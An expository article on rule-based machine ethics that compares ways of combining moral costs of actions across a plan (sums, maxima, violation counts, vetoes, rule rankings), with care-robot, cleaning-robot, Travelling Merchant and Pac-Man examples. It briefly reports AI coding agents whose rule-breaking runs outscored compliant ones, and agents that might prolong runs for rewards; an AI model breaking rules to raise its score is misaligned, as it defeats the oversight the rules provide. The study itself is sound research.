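# Combining the moral costs of actions across a plan in rule-based machine ethics

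## Rules, plans and the cost of an action

Machine ethics is a research field that aims to make computer systems take moral considerations into account when they decide what to do. In its rule-based branch, a designer writes those considerations as explicit rules, such as "do not deceive anyone", and a program checks the system's intended actions against them. When an action breaks a rule, the program can assign it a moral cost, a number that represents how bad the action is. Most tasks, however, take many actions. A robot that fetches medicine has to find it, collect it, carry it through a building and hand it over, and several of these steps may break rules, some more serious than others. To choose between two ways of doing the job, the robot needs a method of combining the costs, and the available methods give conflicting answers even in quite simple cases.

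### Explicit rules in machines

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into them. An ethical impact agent only has effects that matter morally, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles or rules of conduct to its situation. Full ethical agents, modelled on adult humans, also have consciousness and free will. Moor thought the field should aim for explicit agents. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give a practical reason for wanting them in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. When the surroundings keep changing, designers find it increasingly hard to settle the ethics of every course of action beforehand, so the system has to do some of the ethical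 reasoning while it runs.

Designers may translate a moral theory into coded rules (a top-down approach), or a system may learn the rules from data (a bottom-up approach). Some systems combine the two. The problem of combining costs arises whenever the result is a list of explicit rules.

One common design is the rule-based governor. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) describes how the system submits each plan to the governor, which allows or blocks it before the system acts. The design's weakness, according to Nallur, is that somebody must choose the rules in advance, and a system with a fixed list copes badly with situations its designer did not foresee.

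Recent rule sets are small enough to read. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and may have exceptions. Under one rule, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot offers encouragement instead, or asks for input if it has already offered encouragement. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Rule sets for self-driving cars are longer. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) evaluates driving against 25 rules in priority levels. A car breaks one rule by coming within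 about 63 centimetres of another vehicle, and a second by travelling side by side with a vehicle of similar speed at more than 15 metres per second. The program checks every rule at every time step and records a violation when the rule applies and its condition holds.

Even explicit rules can produce verdicts that their writers never intended. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home program that must respond to a fire in the dark. They had given it the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which forbids, among other things, using something bad as the means to something good. They valued the residents' safety at 10 and the lights being on at −1, because lighting consumes resources. The residents needed light to leave, so the program treated the lights as a bad means to their safety and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards moving the negative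 value from the lights being on to the resource consumption, modelled as a further effect of the lights, which would lift the ban.

### From single actions to plans

A state is a description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, who has the medicine, what time it is. An action turns one state into another. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Weiss and Kaminka (2022), in *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs*, set out the standard notation. There is a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a function γ that gives the next state γ(s,a), and a cost function c: S × A → [0, ∞). The expression c(s,a) stands for the cost of action a in state s. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that starts in s₀ passes through the states sᵢ = γ(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), and its actions have the costs

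c₁ = c(s₀, a₁), c₂ = c(s₁, a₂), …, cₙ = c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ).

In ordinary planning, the cost of an action might be road length or fuel, and Weiss and Kaminka note that planners almost always make it depend on the action alone. Moral costs also depend on the circumstances. Picking up a key card is harmless if its owner has agreed and wrong if she has not, although the robot's arm makes the same movement.

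The rule set contains all the moral rules that the program checks actions or plans against. A breach is one counted violation of one rule. The moral cost c(s,a) is zero if the action breaks no rule and positive if it breaks one. Because the cost is never negative, a good action cannot offset a bad one. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, instead uses a utility function that gives both actions and facts positive, zero or negative values.

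Moral philosophers have mostly written principles for judging single actions as obligatory, permissible or wrong. A planner that applied such principles to each step in isolation would make mistakes. Lindner and colleagues describe an action that temporarily lowers utility but is necessary for a much better final state. It looks wrong on its own but may be right as part of the plan. A planner could also wrongly accept thirty small lies because each one looks tolerable by itself. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) says that most existing machine ethics systems nevertheless choose greedily, taking whichever action looks best at the moment.

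Aggregation is the method that turns the costs c₁, …, cₙ into one verdict on the plan, or into a ranking of several plans. Planning software adds the costs by default. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define the cost of a plan as the sum of the costs of its actions, which equals the number of actions when every action costs 1. (Assigning a cost of 1 only to actions that break a rule gives a count of breaches, provided that no action breaks two rules.) They also show how action costs can replace soft goals, which a planner may leave unmet at a penalty, and penalties for conditions to avoid. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) translates ethical rules into soft goals. Together, the two translations can turn a moral rule into a term in an ordinary sum, so addition is easy to adopt whether or not anyone has argued for it.

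In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), each driving rule has violation scores between 0 and 1, which the designer may combine by taking a maximum or minimum, summing, integrating over time, or using a more general norm. Some designers rank the rules instead of giving them numerical weights. Dennis and Fisher define an ethical policy as a set of principles in order of gravity, with ties allowed. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) uses a weaker ordering that may leave some pairs of rules unranked, and its rules score a whole course of events instead of single actions.

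Kolker and colleagues compare two methods in one example. Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His own supply arrives in two hours, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour that he waits. The first method adds up the expected losses. If a death counts as −10, the total is −5 for stealing, which also puts Carla at risk, and −8.4 for waiting. Under a second theory, any chance of breaking the law is wrong. The steps are joined by a logical "or", so a course of action fails if any step might be unlawful, and Hal must wait. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that their framework rests on the philosophical assumption that moral worth can be aggregated at all. Every method that starts from the costs of single actions makes some version of this assumption.

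### A care robot with three plans

A care robot must deliver medicine to a resident by a deadline. It has two rules: do not deceive anyone, and do not take another person's property without permission. Each violation of the first rule has a moral cost of 2, and each violation of the second has a moral cost of 5. Three plans would deliver the medicine on time.

- Plan A: the robot deceives three people, one after another, to get through the building (2, 2, 2).
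- Plan B: the robot takes a nurse's key card without permission (5).
- Plan C: the robot takes the card and also deceives one person on the way (5, 2).

All other actions in the plans cost nothing, no action breaks both rules, and everything happens as the robot expects. The stipulated costs make one act of taking as bad as two and a half deceptions. A real designer would have to defend that ratio.

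| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the costs | 6 | 5 | 7 | B, then A, then C |
| Cost of the worst action | 2 | 5 | 5 | A, then B and C tied |
| Plain count of breaches | 3 | 1 | 2 | B, then C, then A |
| Veto on any breach | rejected | rejected | rejected | no plan left |
| Taking ranked as graver than deception | 0 takings, 3 deceptions | 1 taking, 0 deceptions | 1 taking, 1 deception | A, then B, then C |

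The serious disagreement is over A and B, each of which comes first under two of the methods. Under the sum, B beats A by only one point. If a deception cost 1.6 instead of 2, plan A would total 4.8 and win. The norms available for the driving rules range from adding the costs to taking the maximum. The most familiar one takes the square root of the sum of the squared costs, which gives A about 3.5, B exactly 5 and C about 5.4. Plan A is then the best, as it is when each plan is judged by its worst action, but C is still worse than B, as it is under the sum.

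The sum also shows the problem with choosing greedily. Suppose the robot sees only the first breach in each plan. It chooses a deception at 2 over a taking at 5, but then has to deceive two more people. Its total is 6, although a total of 5 was available.

The strictest method in the table is a veto on any plan that breaks a rule. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) expresses this kind of rule as a formula requiring that no action in the plan be bad, so a single lie makes a plan impermissible. Here the veto means that the robot does nothing and the resident goes without the medicine. The rule set has no rule about late medicine, so that outcome carries no moral cost, which many people would consider a fault in the rules.

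The last row compares takings first, where A has none and B and C have one each, and uses deceptions only to separate B from C. It does not use the numbers 2 and 5. Whole-plan evaluation, in which the verdict depends on the plan's outcome or structure, has no row because the costs do not include the necessary information. The verdict might depend on whether the nurse needed her card that evening, or whether one of the deceptions led to somebody being harmed.

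### Three tests

The example supplies three tests for any method of aggregation. One is whether avoiding enough small breaches can make up for committing a grave one. Plan B avoids three deceptions by committing one taking. Under the sum, this is a good exchange, but it would be a bad one if there were only two deceptions to avoid (4 against 5). If taking ranks above deception, no number of avoided deceptions is enough. Unlimited compensation seems wrong when the grave breach is serious enough. Kolker and colleagues observe that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries equal one death, which they think does not match intuition.

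Another test of a method is whether it registers an extra breach. Plan C contains everything wrong with plan B, plus a deception. The sum of the costs rises from 5 to 7, the count of breaches rises from 1 to 2, and the ranking of rules separates the two plans at its second step. But the cost of the worst action stays at 5. Kolker and colleagues' logical "or" behaves the same way, because once one step has broken the law, a second theft does not change the verdict. Under either method, a robot whose plan already includes one wrong has no reason to avoid adding another that is no worse.

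Finally, the verdict can change when a designer divides the same conduct into different steps. Suppose the model of plan B replaces the single action of taking the card with three: opening the nurse's bag, lifting out the card and walking off with it. The nurse still loses one card. If the designer spreads the cost of 5 evenly over the three actions, the sum is still 5, but the worst action now costs about 1.7, less than a deception, so B ranks above A under the worst-action method. If the designer assigns 5 to each action, the worst action still costs 5, but the sum rises to 15, so A ranks above B under addition.

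## Adding up the costs of every breach

Additive aggregation, the default in planning software, gives a plan π the cost

C(π) = c(s₀, a₁) + c(s₁, a₂) + … + c(sₙ₋₁, aₙ).

The best argument for this formula is that it counts every breach. Each person the care robot deceives has her own complaint, which remains even if the robot also deceived someone else or did something worse elsewhere. Every added or repeated breach raises the total, as the extra deception in plan C did.

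Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) rely on this property in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*. Their method adds up the weights of all the rules that a single decision would break, which they describe as "a sort of utilitarian perspective". Suppose that one rule forbids something, and another tells the agent what to do if it has broken the first. Breaking both rules always has a higher total weight than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designer has chosen, so an agent that has already broken the first rule still has a reason to follow the second and limit the damage.

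The sum also makes trade-offs visible, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which weight to dispute. In one of Engesser and Ciabattoni's examples, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. A rule with weight 1 requires the car to move right, and a rule with weight 2 forbids moving right when a cyclist is there. If there is a cyclist, staying has a cost of 1 and moving right has a cost of 2, so the car should stay where it is.

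Some trade-offs between rules also seem necessary. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, imagine a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly ahead of everything else. It would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk of a collision.

### Working backwards from the goal

Addition has a computational advantage as well. Let V(s) be the lowest total cost at which the robot can reach its goal from state s. Take any plan that begins in s with action a, moves to the next state s′ = γ(s,a) and continues from there with some further plan ρ. Its cost is c(s,a) + C(ρ). The first term is the same whatever ρ is, so the best continuation is simply the cheapest plan from s′, which costs V(s′). Only the choice of a remains:

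V(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + V(s′)], with V = 0 at the goal.

A planner can therefore start at the goal and work backwards. In plan A of the care robot example, V = 2 after two deceptions, because one is still to come, and V = 4 after one deception. Once the robot has taken the key card, V = 0 because it can reach the resident without another breach. Plan C's extra deception would make the continuation cost 2, so it isn't the minimum. At the start, the robot compares 2 + 4 = 6 with 5 + 0 = 5 and takes the card, whereas the greedy robot compared only the immediate costs, 2 and 5.

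The planner computes one value for each state instead of one for each plan. Two options at each of 20 steps make more than a million plans, but if many of those plans pass through the same states, there may be only a few dozen states.

This works because costs already incurred don't change how the possible continuations rank. A past cost of 7, for example, adds 7 to the total for every continuation. However, the cost of an action must depend only on the current state and the action. If a third lie to the same person is worse than the first, the state has to include the number of lies the robot has told that person, and every record of this kind multiplies the number of states. When an action has several possible outcomes, the planner replaces V(s′) with the probability-weighted average of V over those outcomes.

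### Breaches that lie far ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and gradually works out which behaviour brings the best total. Many such agents run with no fixed end, so their totals could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks each cost according to how far ahead it lies. Most papers write the factor as γ. That letter already stands for the next-state function here, so the factor is β below:

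V(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + βV(s′)].

A breach t steps ahead counts βᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where β is the discount factor. A breach 20 steps ahead therefore counts for about 12 per cent of an immediate one if β is 0.9, and about 82 per cent if β is 0.99.

Discounting is harmless as a mathematical device but hard to defend as a moral judgement, because someone whom the robot deceives in 20 steps' time suffers the same wrong as someone it deceives now. Discounting can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the robot takes the card at the first step of plan B, and in plan A it deceives people at the first, third and fifth steps. With a factor of 0.9, plan A costs 2 + 1.62 + 1.31 = 4.93 and beats plan B, which still costs 5. Longer corridors between the three people would lower plan A's cost further.

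The robot also gains by putting off a breach it cannot avoid, since waiting one step before taking the card lowers the moral cost from 5 to 4.5. None of this is necessary for the care robot, because all its plans end.

### A cleaning robot that suspends its rules

An early system based on a discounted sum comes from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, a paper for the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They wanted a robot to act sensibly when it could not obey all its rules, or norms, at once. They wrote the norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "at some future time". Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot had four:

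- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

The program turns each norm into an automaton, a simple device that changes state as events unfold and so tracks whether the norm can still be satisfied. At every time step the robot chooses a physical action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. When the robot suspends a norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the robot pays the norm's weight. If Wₜ is the total weight of the norms that it suspends at step t, the violation cost is

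Viol = W₀ + βW₁ + β²W₂ + …, with β = 0.99.

The program then looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected cost. It uses value iteration, which applies the recursion to every state repeatedly until the values settle.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the robot in four situations. In the simplest, it had only the cleaning norm, which it could not fully satisfy because a person kept making messes and the battery kept running down. The robot sometimes suspended the norm to recharge, because with a flat battery it would have had to suspend the norm permanently.

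In the second situation, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle would evaporate in three steps. Waiting cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, against 200 for the damage, so the robot waited. In the third situation, there was broken glass on the floor, and a person had a 0.125 probability of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step cost at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, against 200 for the damage from vacuuming it up, so the robot vacuumed.

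In the last situation, the robot could also warn the person about the glass, at the risk of interrupting a phone call. The robot needed one step to reach the person, and the probability that the call would still be going on was 0.8, so the warning cost 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor for ever cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 was below 200, so the robot gave the warning and never cleaned up. This result depends on both the discount factor and the weights. With a factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, leaving the glass for ever would cost 200, the total would be about 204, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass.

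Kasenberg and Scheutz called it debatable whether later violations should count for less. They considered stopping the sum after a fixed number of steps, but thought this would be similarly short-sighted. They also considered averaging the cost per step over an endless run, but then a temporary violation would not matter at all. Their program also needs the probability of each outcome of each action in advance, and these probabilities are rarely available for a robot in a real building.

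### Counting violations in the Travelling Merchant

Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, has developed systems that learn without such a model. An early one, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), gave the agent a fixed penalty whenever its action broke a rule. The agent first minimised its discounted total of penalties, and used the rewards for its task only to choose among equally compliant options. The size of the penalty made no difference, because doubling every penalty leaves the order of the options unchanged. But an action that broke two rules received the same penalty as an action that broke one.

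*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a game called the Travelling Merchant. The merchant crosses a map towards a market, collecting wood and ore on the way, and bandits attack it in certain areas. A "pacifist" rule set forbids it to enter these areas. If it is in one anyway and bandits attack, it must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating.

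On the first map, the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area but could avoid another. With the fixed penalty, it learned to avoid the second area but fought the bandits in the first. Fighting broke both rules and unloading broke only one, but the penalty was the same, and fighting let the merchant keep its goods.

Neufeld's solution was to count the violations for each combination of state and action. The algorithm works as follows:

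1. It lists the facts that hold in the state, adds the fact that the agent performs the action, and combines them with the rules.
2. It runs a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by logic, to find out what is obligatory and what is true.
3. It adds one to the count for every statement that the prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be true.

When the merchant fights in a dangerous area, it should be outside the area and it should be negotiating, and it is doing neither, so the count is 2. When it unloads, the prover can derive that it is negotiating, and the count is 1. (The program can also compute all these counts before training begins.)

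The agent first keeps the actions that lead to the lowest expected discounted number of non-compliant steps. From these it then selects the ones with the fewest violations at the present step, and it uses the task rewards to settle any remaining tie. The sum over time counts non-compliant steps, so a step with five violations adds no more than a step with one. All the rules carry the same weight, although Neufeld suggests weighting violations in future work. Without discounting, this method would choose plan B for the care robot, because B has one non-compliant step and A has three.

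With counting, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. Neufeld then tested a map with four dangerous areas. At one point the merchant could either enter an avoidable area and meet no more after it, or stay out and later be forced through two others. It entered, committing one breach immediately instead of two later, and unloaded its goods when the bandits attacked.

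An agent that only minimised violations at the present step would have stayed out. Neufeld describes a similar problem for a self-driving car with a supervisor that blocks illegal actions as they come up. The car enters a one-way street that leads to a private road, and must then either trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had considered the rules when planning its route would not have entered the street.

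Discounting limits this kind of foresight. If β is the discount factor, one breach now costs 1 and two breaches k steps ahead cost 2βᵏ. When β is 0.9, two breaches seven steps away cost 0.96, so the agent would commit them to avoid the single breach now. When β is 0.99, it would do the same once the two breaches are 69 steps away.

Learning also makes the trade-offs harder to inspect, because the trained agent works from numerical estimates that no longer show which rules they reflect. Neufeld therefore proposes a reporting module. Whenever the agent chooses an action that violates at least one rule, the module runs the theorem prover again and lists the number of violations for each action that was available.

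### A separate penalty for each rule

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024), the agent learns to minimise penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) treat each rule as a separate objective in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus the penalty rᵢ for every rule i that it breaks. They proved that an agent which complies with every rule as far as possible also minimises the discounted number of violations of each one. Such behaviour may not exist when rules conflict, so they handle conflicts with a ranking.

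The separate estimates make it easier to change the rules. A designer can suspend a rule by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent. An exception is a term that cancels a penalty. In one experiment, the merchant's penalty for extracting wood was 88.1, and a permission to extract wood when it had none offset the penalty by 88.1, so extracting wood under the permission carried no net penalty.

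In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues applied summed penalties to the arcade game Pac-Man, using neural networks to handle the much larger number of states. Without rules, an agent trained with one of their two learning methods ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. Under a "vegan" rule against eating ghosts, this fell to about 0.009, and the average score fell from 1,490 to 869.

They then added a conflicting rule of higher priority, which required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. The more successful method ate about one ghost per game and missed the deadline in fewer than 4 per cent of games, so it usually committed only the unavoidable breach. The other method missed the deadline in about 40 per cent of games. Penalties for missed deadlines are hard to learn from because they arrive long after the choices that caused them. Training on the conflicting rules failed when the agents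 had to learn from images of the screen.

### Objections and repairs

The most familiar objection to adding up costs is that enough trivial breaches can outweigh a grave one. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights and no discounting, 8,001 interrupted conversations are worse than one injury, yet few people would want a robot to injure somebody to prevent those interruptions.

A defender of the sum can reply that the weights are wrong. If taking property cost 7 instead of 5, plan A would win, with a cost of 6 against plan B's 7. But with a fourth deception, plan A would cost 8, and the problem would return. The designer could raise the weight until no possible number of deceptions could reach it, although the sum would then only reproduce a ranking of the rules. Kasenberg and Scheutz's system comes close to this. With their discount factor, breaking the other three norms at every step for ever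 costs 206 × 100 = 20,600, about half as much as one immediate injury. But with such large weights, small risks of the gravest breach start to dominate the sum. A 1 per cent chance of an injury costs 400, as much as damaging the robot twice.

Another repair is to cap the total that one rule can contribute. With a cap of 4 on deception, plan A costs 4 and beats plan B, and no number of deceptions can outweigh a taking. However, every deception after the second then adds nothing to the total. The designer could instead halve the cost with each repetition, so that three deceptions cost 2, 1 and 0.5, and the total always stays below 4. Every deception would still add something, but deceiving the third person would count a quarter as much as deceiving the first, although the robot wrongs both in the same way. Both schemes also complicate the recursion, because the cost of the next deception depends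 on how many came before, so the state has to include that number.

Limiting the number of times a plan can breach each rule is stricter than only adding up the costs. If the designer allows at most two deceptions in a plan, plan A is ruled out, and the choice between B and C depends on their total costs. The first two deceptions add 2 each to a plan's cost, while a third disqualifies the plan even if every alternative is much worse. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which Neufeld adapts, instead treats all results that meet a threshold as equally good, so if the threshold allowed two deceptions, two would be no worse than none. Neufeld sets the threshold for compliance at zero so that every breach counts against a plan.

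Critics may also object that the sum penalises long plans. An action that breaks no rule adds nothing to the sum, but a plan that achieves more usually gives the robot more occasions to break a rule. If the robot delivers medicine to thirty residents and deceives three people, the cost is 6. If it serves one resident and deceives one person, the cost is 2, so the sum favours the smaller job. Doing nothing often has the lowest cost. Neufeld and colleagues found that when the merchant's only rule was to keep out of dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out. With a higher-priority rule to reach the market before sunset, it went through the one dangerous area it could not avoid. A duty to act, with a cost for failing to fulfil it, therefore removes some of the bias, but the designer has to think of it beforehand.

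Dividing the total by the number of steps would be a poor solution, because the robot could lower its average by walking up and down the corridor. If plan B takes ten steps, its average cost is 0.5 per step, and adding ten harmless steps would halve it. Rewarding compliance creates a similar incentive. Neufeld and colleagues explain that an agent may try to prolong its run to collect more of these rewards, so their systems punish violations instead.

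The lack of an agreed scale for the weights is harder to deal with. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking of plans, so doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. To choose between plans A and B, the designer only has to decide whether taking the card is more or less than three times as bad as one deception. This is easier than defending the exact numbers 5 and 2, but people may still disagree, and a set of 25 rules needs 24 such ratios. Overlapping rules distort the total further by counting the same wrong twice.

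A program can find penalties that produce the desired behaviour, but these penalties don't measure the moral cost of breaking a rule. The 2025 system by Neufeld and colleagues computes penalties from a ranking of the rules. In one experiment, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding dangerous areas, yet the penalty was 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The second penalty was larger because a penalty has to cancel whatever the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and the route through a second dangerous area led to more resources. In another experiment, with a different second rule and a merchant that had to keep moving towards the market, the penalty for entering a dangerous area was only 2.9, although entering one was no less wrong.

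For Pac-Man, the 2026 system searched for penalties by testing 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000 for each rule set and scoring the resulting behaviour. The designer still has to decide how much each rule contributes to the score.

Neufeld's violation counting uses no weights, partly because the effects of graded penalties are hard to predict in complex environments. But a plain count in effect gives every violation the same weight, so by that measure taking the nurse's key card is exactly as bad as deceiving one person.

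## Judging a plan by its worst action

A designer who thinks that small breaches should never add up to a grave one can stop adding and let the worst action decide. There are two ways of doing this. Worst-case aggregation gives a plan π the cost

M(π) = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

and prefers the plan with the lowest M. A veto sets a limit L and permits a plan only if every action in it costs at most L, which amounts to requiring M(π) ≤ L. The maximum ranks plans. The veto only divides them into permitted and forbidden ones, so the designer needs another method, such as the sum, to choose among those that pass.

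For the care robot, M is 2 for plan A and 5 for plans B and C. A limit of 1 permits none of the plans, a limit of 3 permits only plan A, and a limit of 5 permits all three. Both forms concern the worst thing the robot does, not the worst result that might follow, which is a separate matter when outcomes are uncertain.

Lindner and colleagues define a veto of this kind, which they call the deontological principle. (Deontological theories judge an action by what it is, regardless of its consequences.) The principle permits a plan only if u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ, where u is their utility function. We can define an action's moral cost as −u(a) if its utility is negative and zero otherwise. The cost is then zero exactly when the utility is zero or more, so the principle is a veto with L = 0. This definition drops the positive utilities, but they don't affect whether the principle permits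 a plan.

Lindner and colleagues apply the principle to two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. They give pulling the lever a utility of 0 and pushing the man a utility of −1, so the principle permits pulling and forbids pushing, although each would kill one person and save five. A utility of −0.01 or −1,000 would also forbid the push, because the verdict depends only on which actions the designer marks as bad.

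### Planning with a maximum

A planner can still work backwards from the goal. Let W(s) be the lowest value of M among all the plans that lead from state s to the goal. Take a plan that begins with action a, moves to s′ = γ(s,a) and continues with some plan ρ. Its worst action is either a itself or the worst action in ρ, so its cost is max[c(s,a), M(ρ)]. Choosing a continuation with a lower M can reduce this cost or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. The planner therefore loses nothing by taking the continuation with the lowest M, which is W(s′):

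W(s) = min over a of max[c(s,a), W(s′)], with W = 0 at the goal.

This assumes that each action has one known outcome. In the care robot example, W is 2 after the first deception and 0 after the robot has taken the key card. At the start, the robot compares max[2, 2] = 2 with max[5, 0] = 5 and starts plan A.

Ties cause more trouble than they do under addition, because a worse continuation always increases a plan's total cost but may not increase its maximum. Suppose plan A is unavailable and the robot has to take the card. If it takes the card first and then consults W again, it will choose the harmless continuation (0) over the deception (2), and so follow plan B instead of plan C. But if the opportunity to deceive comes before the taking, both options have a value of 5 when the robot chooses, and it may deceive someone for no reason. A similar problem arises when a deception leads back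 to the same state. If W is already 2 there, repeating the deception does not raise it, and the planner needs another rule, such as a preference for fewer steps, to stop the robot from repeating it indefinitely.

The veto is easier to program because the designer can remove every action that exceeds the limit and give the rest to an ordinary planner. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) does this for the deontological principle by keeping only the good and neutral actions. If the goal cannot be reached with the remaining actions, no permissible plan exists. Checking a finished plan takes a single pass through its actions.

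### Compensation, length and explanation

Using the maximum cost rules out compensation, so the designer does not have to find a large enough weight. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the maximum is 5 for 8,001 interrupted conversations and 40,000 for one injury. Because only the order of the costs matters, any two numbers that place taking above deception give the same ranking of the care robot's plans, and the designer does not have to defend the ratio of 5 to 2.

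Length alone does not make a plan worse. A plan in which a robot serves thirty residents and deceives three people has the same moral cost, 2, as one in which it serves one resident and deceives one person. Adding harmless steps does not change the moral cost either, so the robot gains nothing by padding its plan.

Refusing to let a plan's benefits compensate for a violation is particularly useful when breaking a rule improves the result. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software, on a prediction task with rules about the use of data. Five runs that broke one of the rules scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best of the 302 runs that kept the rules scored 0.7695. Choosing the highest score would therefore have selected a run that broke a rule, even after a deduction of 0.05 for the breach, whereas a veto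 would have excluded all five.

A verdict that rests on one action is also easy to explain, because the program can name the action. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, a care robot tries to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. A human moderator who doubts the lying plan can suggest begging instead. The program then makes a second plan and reports that the original is impermissible "because lying to Frank is bad", whereas begging is not bad. This explanation is contrastive because it gives the reason one plan is acceptable and the other is not.

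When a plan contains several bad actions, Krarup and colleagues distinguish sufficient reasons for rejecting it from necessary ones. Under a veto at zero, the taking and the deception in plan C are each a sufficient reason. The necessary reason is the pair, because the robot would have to drop both to make the plan permissible. Explaining the sum is more cumbersome, because the program has to cite three deceptions, one taking and the weights of both rules to justify preferring plan B to plan A by 5 to 6.

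Krarup and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a robot's judgements. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read the robot's judgement of the lever case, with an explanation based on the deontological principle, a utilitarian one (choose the best result) or a do-no-harm one. Some explanations of each type also covered the alternative action, which made six conditions. The participants then rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four possible judgements about the footbridge.

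People who had read the deontological explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had read the utilitarian one, and the difference was statistically significant. Whether the explanation covered the alternative action made no significant difference. These results give only modest support for the veto, because the utilitarian explanation, that "five saved lives is better than one saved life", also conveyed its principle, and there was no group without an explanation for comparison. Each plan also consisted of a single choice, so the study does not show whether naming one bad action helps people understand a plan with fifty actions.

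### Extra and repeated breaches

The maximum doesn't separate plan B from plan C, and it also doesn't change when an action is repeated. Plan A would still rank above plan B if plan A required three hundred deceptions, and many people would find that ranking as hard to accept as injuring someone to prevent 8,001 interruptions.

Comparing the next-worst breaches would break the tie between B and C, and so would comparing the sums of plans with the same maximum. Neither change affects the ranking of the plan with three hundred deceptions, because its maximum of 2 is already lower than 5. The problem is most awkward when two costs are close. Under this method, a plan with a thousand actions that cost 4.9 each ranks above a plan with one action that costs 5, so a small error in estimating one cost can decide the ranking even when one plan contains far more breaches.

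Combining a veto with the sum avoids much of this if the designer sets the limit within a wide gap between costs. Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights leave such a gap between damage to the robot (200) and an injury (40,000). A limit of 1,000 would forbid any action certain to injure someone, and the robot would still add up the costs of dirty rooms, interruptions and damage to itself. The designer would have to defend the choice of limit, but would not have to say how many interruptions equal an injury.

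### When no plan passes

A strict veto may rule out every plan, as a veto on any breach did in the care robot example. One response is to raise the limit until a plan passes. The lowest limit that works is W(s₀), the value of the recursion at the starting state, which is 2 for the care robot. A veto with this fallback permits exactly the plans that worst-case aggregation ranks first, so it is no longer a separate method.

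Some researchers think a system that can never break a rule is badly designed. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish constraints, which make an action impossible, from norms, which an agent can violate and which should tolerate exceptions. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. In another, a robot guide dog disobeys a command to go forward because a car is running a red light. They argue that designers can write constraints that exactly fit every situation only in small, controlled environments. If a planner has deleted speeding from the taxi's options, the taxi cannot speed even in an emergency.

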